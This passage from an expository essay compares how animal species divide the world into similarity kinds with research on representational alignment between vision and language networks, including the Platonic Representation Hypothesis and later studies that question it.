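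The argument from divergence therefore does not refute the shared-kinds view, but its failure does not support that view either. The positive evidence comes from cases where species have matching similarity spaces and common ancestry does not explain the agreement, such as simple odours in ants and rats. The agreement is modest, because these cases mostly concern physical or chemical resemblance.

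### Several similarity structures, all real

Some philosophers accept that similarity spaces differ between species but deny that this makes them subjective. Mohan Matthen calls his version of this view pluralistic realism. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Seeing, Doing, and Knowing* explains it with two objects that look the same colour to a person and different colours to a pigeon. The person and the pigeon can both be right, because the standard for classifying correctly depends on the sensory system. According to Metapsychology's review of the same book, Matthen ties these standards to what an animal needs to deal with its environment. His earlier paper *The Disunity of Color* (1999) argues against defining colour by human experience and counts any use of wavelength differences to build visual representations as colour vision.

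Pluralists have to explain how one flower can have a human colour and a pigeon colour at once. In *Inter-species variation in colour perception*, Allen (2009) responds to an old argument against the reality of colour. According to this argument, an object appears one colour to a person and another to a pigeon, it cannot be both, and there is no good reason to prefer either viewer, so it is neither. Allen rejects the assumption that it cannot be both. An object cannot be both square and circular, because these are values of the same property, shape, but it can be square and heavy, because shape and weight vary independently.

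Allen argues that human colours and pigeon colours are related in the way shape and weight are. The human hue circle has no gap for a new hue. Stretching the circle to make room would change how similar the existing hues are to one another, and he thinks these similarities are part of what makes each hue the hue it is. The extra pigeon colours must therefore vary along other dimensions. He thinks surfaces have many colour properties that don't depend on any viewer, and each species perceives some of them.

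Allen also relies on Wright and Cumming's finding that pigeons switch from one colour to another at 540 nanometres, where people see no boundary. This is weak support, because people can share a hue circle and still divide it in different places, as they do with blue and green. His main argument is stronger, but it may divide colours too finely. If any change in the similarities makes a different property, a trichromatic capuchin whose two longer-wave cones peak 11 nanometres apart would see different kinds of colour from one whose cones peak 29 nanometres apart. Allen could accept this, but then colours would vary within a troop as well as between species.

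A physicalist account avoids some of this by identifying colours with types of surface reflectance. Davies (2014) explains that which types count as colours may depend on a perceiver's interests, but whether an object has a given type of reflectance is still a matter of fact. For example, the surfaces that look the same to a honeybee form a definite physical set, and would do so even if there were no honeybees.

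Bee colours are real, but that doesn't make them natural kinds. A set of reflectances chosen at random is just as definite. Whether bee colours are natural kinds depends on whether surfaces that look alike to a bee are alike in other ways, such as how much nectar the flowers offer. Colour can mislead here, because some plants gain visits by sharing a colour with their neighbours. Quine made a similar distinction in a note that Hubálek (2025) uses to open a discussion of Quine's realism: "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds."

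### Kinds relative to an agent's project

Other philosophers hold that there is more than one set of natural kinds. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, defines a natural kind relative to a domain, as a category that a successful science of that domain cannot do without. A plant can belong both to the species *Brassica oleracea* and to the kind Brussels sprouts. Magnus quotes T. E. Wilkerson's summary of a related view, that farmers, gardeners and zookeepers each concentrate on different features, all of them real. Animal species might likewise divide the world by different real features.

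Magnus's main animal example is the alarm calls of meerkats, which Marta Manser and colleagues studied. Meerkats give one call for eagles and goshawks and another for ground predators such as jackals, and they flee into their holes in response to either. They also have a "recruitment" call that brings the group together. They give it for snakes, predators' droppings and urine, and meerkats from rival groups. A zoologist would not classify a cobra with jackal droppings, but the same response suits both because the group needs to approach and either inspect or drive off whatever is there.

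Biologists need this odd category to explain the recruitment call, so Magnus counts the category as a natural kind for the study of meerkats in their habitat. The philosopher Paul Churchland objects that such kinds are "merely practical" because they depend on accidents of evolution. Magnus replies that a kind can be both practical and real. He also denies that his definition allows any category to count as a natural kind, since no classification of the contents of people's pockets would help to explain keys and lint.

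His reply to Churchland seems right, but the meerkat example gives the shared-kinds view little support. Cobras and jackal droppings have almost nothing in common except how meerkats should respond to them. The fact that droppings carry parasites, for example, gives no information about cobras. The category is real because meerkats exist and behave as they do, whereas the shared-kinds view concerns groupings that other species could also find. The aerial call comes closer to picking out a grouping of that sort, since eagles and goshawks resemble each other in anatomy, hunting and descent as well as in the danger they pose.

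### Information for a way of life

The psychologist James Gibson approached perception through action. On the usual theory, many different scenes could produce the same image, so the brain has to use prior knowledge to work out which one it is seeing. Warren defends Gibson's alternative, that within an animal's habitat, each property the animal can perceive has some pattern of stimulation that specifies it. The dissertation *Seeing Things As We Do* takes the related position that perception succeeds by guiding action, rather than by matching properties that are independent of any perceiver.

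Warren's example of a property perceived in this way is ice that a narwhal cannot break through. Sea water becomes saltier beneath freezing ice, and the male narwhal's tusk contains tiny channels open to the sea that seem to register changes in salt. When researchers alternated salt and fresh water around the tusks of six males, the saltier water raised their heart rates by 15 per cent. Warren concludes that a narwhal whose tusk detects the saltier water under the ice perceives an impenetrable surface. However, the experiment supports only the claim that narwhals react to salt, and most females have no tusk, although they too must come up to breathe.

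On the ecological view, a species can perceive correctly in its own habitat and make mistakes elsewhere. To an elephantnose fish, a metal sphere 3 centimetres away seems as distant as a cube at 4.5 centimetres. Warren notes that perfect metal spheres are rare in the fish's rivers, so the cue it uses for distance is reliable there. In the same way, a similarity space tuned to one habitat can follow real regularities that do not hold in another. Uexküll's tick can find mammals by warmth and butyric acid only where few other things are warm and smell of the acid, and Quine's forager, who relies on colour, does well only where colour indicates ripeness.

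## What animal senses can and cannot tell us about AI models trained on different data

AI researchers have a dispute similar to the one between the shared-kinds and local-tuning views. Some hold that artificial neural networks trained on different data, such as photographs and text, learn to treat the same things as similar because the data describe one world. Others think the agreement is partial and reflects what the networks' training had in common. Both sides measure this agreement as representational alignment, the degree to which two networks treat the same items as similar to one another. Animals seem like a natural source of evidence because species also receive different data about one world.

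### Two claims that networks converge

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. Someone who wants to know whether the air in a room will melt butter needs to know its temperature but doesn't need to know where each molecule is. According to the hypothesis, the world determines which summaries, such as temperature, are useful, so people and many kinds of AI system should learn roughly the same ones. This matters for AI safety because a system with humanlike concepts would be easier to instruct and inspect.

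*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they are trained on. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality behind them.

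Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect neural networks to develop similar representations. Few ways of representing the world work for many tasks at once, so fewer are open to a network that learns more tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and they also tend towards simple solutions. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

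They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, in which a network learns which observations occur close together in time. Such a network ends up with a similarity between two observations *a* and *b* of

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Suppose a dog appears in 10 per cent of short stretches of time, a dog lead in 5 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. By chance they would coincide in 0.5 per cent, so the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm about 2.1. A dog and a teapot that coincide only by chance have a ratio of 1 and a similarity of 0. If every event produces exactly one distinct image and one distinct caption, the probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities.

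Animal senses do not meet this condition, because different events can produce the same signal. If a tiger and a thicket look the same colour to a deer, the deer cannot learn from colour alone which one is dangerous. Huh and colleagues accept that images and text also lose information, and suggest that this limits how closely two networks can align, depending on how much information their inputs share.

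### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure of alignment is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Researchers give a set of images to a vision network and the images' captions to a language network, then find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, across all items.

In an example with six captioned photographs, of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a car, a lorry and a boat, and *k* = 2, the dog's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat in the vision network. In the language network they are the cat and the car, perhaps because captions often mention dogs in cars. The lists share one of their two items, so the dog scores 0.5. If the wolf, the car and the boat also score 0.5, and the cat and the lorry score 1, the average is 0.67. Two unrelated networks would score 0.4 on average, because each list contains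 two of the five other items. The chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision networks using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language network predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

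### Finer comparisons with more items

With only 1,024 items, two networks may match an item to the same neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the same 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. In a large collection, the two networks might find different good matches. For example, a vision network might match a photograph of a car to one of another car in the same pose, while a language network matches the photograph's caption to one about the same make of car.

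For one vision network and one language network, increasing the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The ten-neighbour score is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the networks are still related. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical arrangements would agree at every scale, however small the chance level.

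When the researchers set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. At 15 million items this means 150,000 neighbours for each query, so the score tests whether the networks agree on broad categories, but not whether they agree on which two cars are most alike. Networks for text and video, and for text and audio, showed the same pattern in collections of up to 100,000 items.

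A score based on a fixed number of neighbours is harder to keep high as a collection grows, because ten neighbours cover a smaller region. The fall could therefore reflect the measure rather than the networks. However, Koepke and colleagues tested pairs of networks that process the same kind of data, and these still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. In two of the three pairs, both networks came from the same family, which makes agreement easier, but a vision pair from different families also held up much better than the image–text pairs.

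Poor captions do not explain the gap either. The researchers had an AI model describe each image in up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved the agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the pairwise distances, much like the correlation of brain and behaviour tables in Mur's study, image–text agreement reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision networks for the whole collection, and 77 to 85 per cent within single categories. The gap was smaller within categories, which fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that the networks differ mainly in how they arrange the members of a category.

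Koepke and colleagues also doubt that better language networks will close the gap. They tested 55 networks, including some stronger than any in the original study. These stronger networks did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on two tests closer to next-word prediction. They describe the result as "overlapping Umwelten" instead of one shared reality, because images and text share broad categories but differ in how the details are arranged.

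### Correcting for chance

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only lists of neighbours, whereas other measures use all the distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size inflates the scores from these other measures. A network that describes each item with more numbers appears more similar to other networks, even when the networks are unrelated. A network with more layers also gives researchers more layers to compare, and they usually report the best match, which rises with the number of comparisons.

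To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then recompute the score many times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score *s* with a maximum of 1 becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if *s* is below the threshold. Suppose a small language network scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the larger network no longer looks more aligned.

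Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment, a common global measure, correlated at 0.86 with the language network's capability. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

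Koepke and colleagues reply that these two results are the same result. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1 per cent of the set, so the "local" score measures the same coarse categories as the global measures. This is a good reason not to read the surviving agreement as fine-grained, but it does not explain why the correction weakened the trend in one measure and not in the other.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference partly to the correction itself. Gröger and colleagues took the best match over all layers before correcting it, and the threshold for that maximum depends on the layers with the highest chance scores. In one family of language networks, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, from the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original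 sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Shi and colleagues also point out that two networks can rank all distances in the same order and still differ on a global measure. If three distances are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another, every item has the same neighbours in both, but the proportions differ. Animal researchers must likewise decide whether two species perceive things alike only if their distances match, or whether the same order is enough. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends convergence with another measure, the directions from one item to another. It reports that these are largely preserved across 44 vision and language networks even where the items' positions differ.

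### Where the agreement comes from

Even the coarse agreement may reflect human choices more than the structure of the world. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, note that vision networks learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, and often from categories that people named. Captions add another human choice, since the writer decides what to mention. A vision network and a language network may therefore agree on dogs and cars because people photograph and write about them, in which case the networks share a human *Umwelt*.

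The networks also resemble one another in design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language networks by centred kernel alignment and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates this measure, so neither score reflects resemblance alone, but the result shows that some agreement can exist before a network has learned anything about the world.

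Agreement between models also depends on the items they are tested on. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked Wikipedia images by how closely four vision networks agreed about them. On the images with the most agreement, vision networks matched language networks up to twice as well as on the others. Some images may be less ambiguous for any observer, which was also one explanation for the agreement between monkeys, people and networks on hard images.

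Comparisons with human brains do not separate these causes. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that language networks and brains may share abstract structure. Several studies found that larger networks predict brain activity better, but one found that this advantage shrank or reversed after correcting for the extra numbers that larger networks provide for fitting. Most studies also used a fitted formula to translate between network and brain, which makes agreement easier to find. In any case, a language network trained on human writing should resemble a human brain more than it resembles a bat's.

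### How far species resemble networks

Species and networks show a similar pattern of partial agreement. Monkeys and people find many of the same photographs hard, but monkeys did not learn to separate things related to fire from things related to water. Bosch and colleagues expect such partial agreement and attribute it to overlap in the conditions under which two systems develop. For example, echoes, light and touch all reveal solid obstacles, so animals that must avoid obstacles should represent them whichever sense they use.

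Bosch and colleagues go too far when they treat systematic differences between species as adaptations. A difference can also be systematic because a species inherited it from its ancestors, as bees probably inherited their receptors. Differences between networks may likewise result from their design and serve no purpose.

A dolphin can recognise by sight a shape it has met only by echo. This is the weakest parallel with AI models trained on different data, because the dolphin, like the elephantnose fish, learned with both senses in one brain. Its ability therefore doesn't prove that two kinds of data lead to one representation. The vision and language networks in these studies were mostly trained separately, and researchers had to match captions to images before they could compare the networks.

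People who gain sight after being born blind are a closer parallel, because they learned touch without vision. Huh and colleagues predict that such people could not immediately match shapes they see to shapes they know by touch, but would quickly learn to do so, and they cite a study of children that supports this. Quick learning suggests that the two arrangements are easy to connect, but it does not show that they were the same beforehand. The children also still had one brain and one body with which to connect them.

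Monkeys and people agree about what looks similar partly because they inherited similar visual systems. Neural networks can agree for a comparable reason, since engineers reuse designs and training data. Comparing two networks is therefore not automatically a more independent test than comparing two species.

Bosch and colleagues note that animals also face limits on energy, wiring and brain size that most networks do not. A mantis shrimp may discriminate colours coarsely because its brain is small. The Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues concerns what happens as networks grow, and no species' brain grows a thousandfold while its eyes stay the same, so differences between species cannot refute it. Bosch and colleagues think that extra brain capacity would not give a bee human representations. For colours this must be partly right, since no brain could separate a bee's metamers, but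 Huh and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to shared information. The two sides differ over whether systems that received the same information would still disagree.

Animal experiments use few stimuli. The dolphins in Tomonaga's study matched nine shapes, and even the marmosets in Kell's study saw only 400 images. If 1,024 items are too few to reveal fine differences between two networks, these sets are probably too small to show fine agreement between two species.

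### The animal results closest to the question

The odour comparison between ants and rats is the most like comparing two separately trained networks, because the species have unrelated receptors and no experimenter trained them to agree. But they agree about chemical similarity, while the natural abstraction hypothesis requires agreement about categories such as food or predators.

Results from monkeys bear more directly on the role of human data. In Zhang's tests, monkeys most resembled networks trained without language, and people most resembled networks trained with it. If networks converged on the same picture of the world regardless of their data, adding text should make little difference to whether they resemble a monkey or a person. This evidence is only suggestive, because the networks differed in more than language. The odour maps are evidence for such convergence, unless they work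 across species mostly because of chemistry.

Colour gives the clearest reason to be careful with the claim that models trained on different data converge on a representation of reality. Huh and colleagues reproduced a finding that language networks arrange colour words much as people arrange colours, and they recovered a similar layout from how often colours occur near one another in photographs. They present this as two kinds of data leading to one representation. But most of the text was written by people with normal three-cone colour vision, and the photographs came from cameras designed to match that vision. A bee's colour space is just as real and has a different layout. The experiment is good evidence that text and photographs carry the same human colour space, but it doesn't show that this space exists independently of human vision.

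Researchers could test the hypotheses more rigorously by training networks on data that mimic the senses of different species. Bosch and colleagues recommend training on neglected kinds of data such as smells and echoes. One network could learn from bat-like echoes of fields and woods, and another from ultraviolet, blue and green images of the same places, both without labels or captions. If both networks separated conifers from broad-leaved trees, and still agreed when the collection contained a million plants, it would be much harder to attribute their agreement to human photographers and writers.
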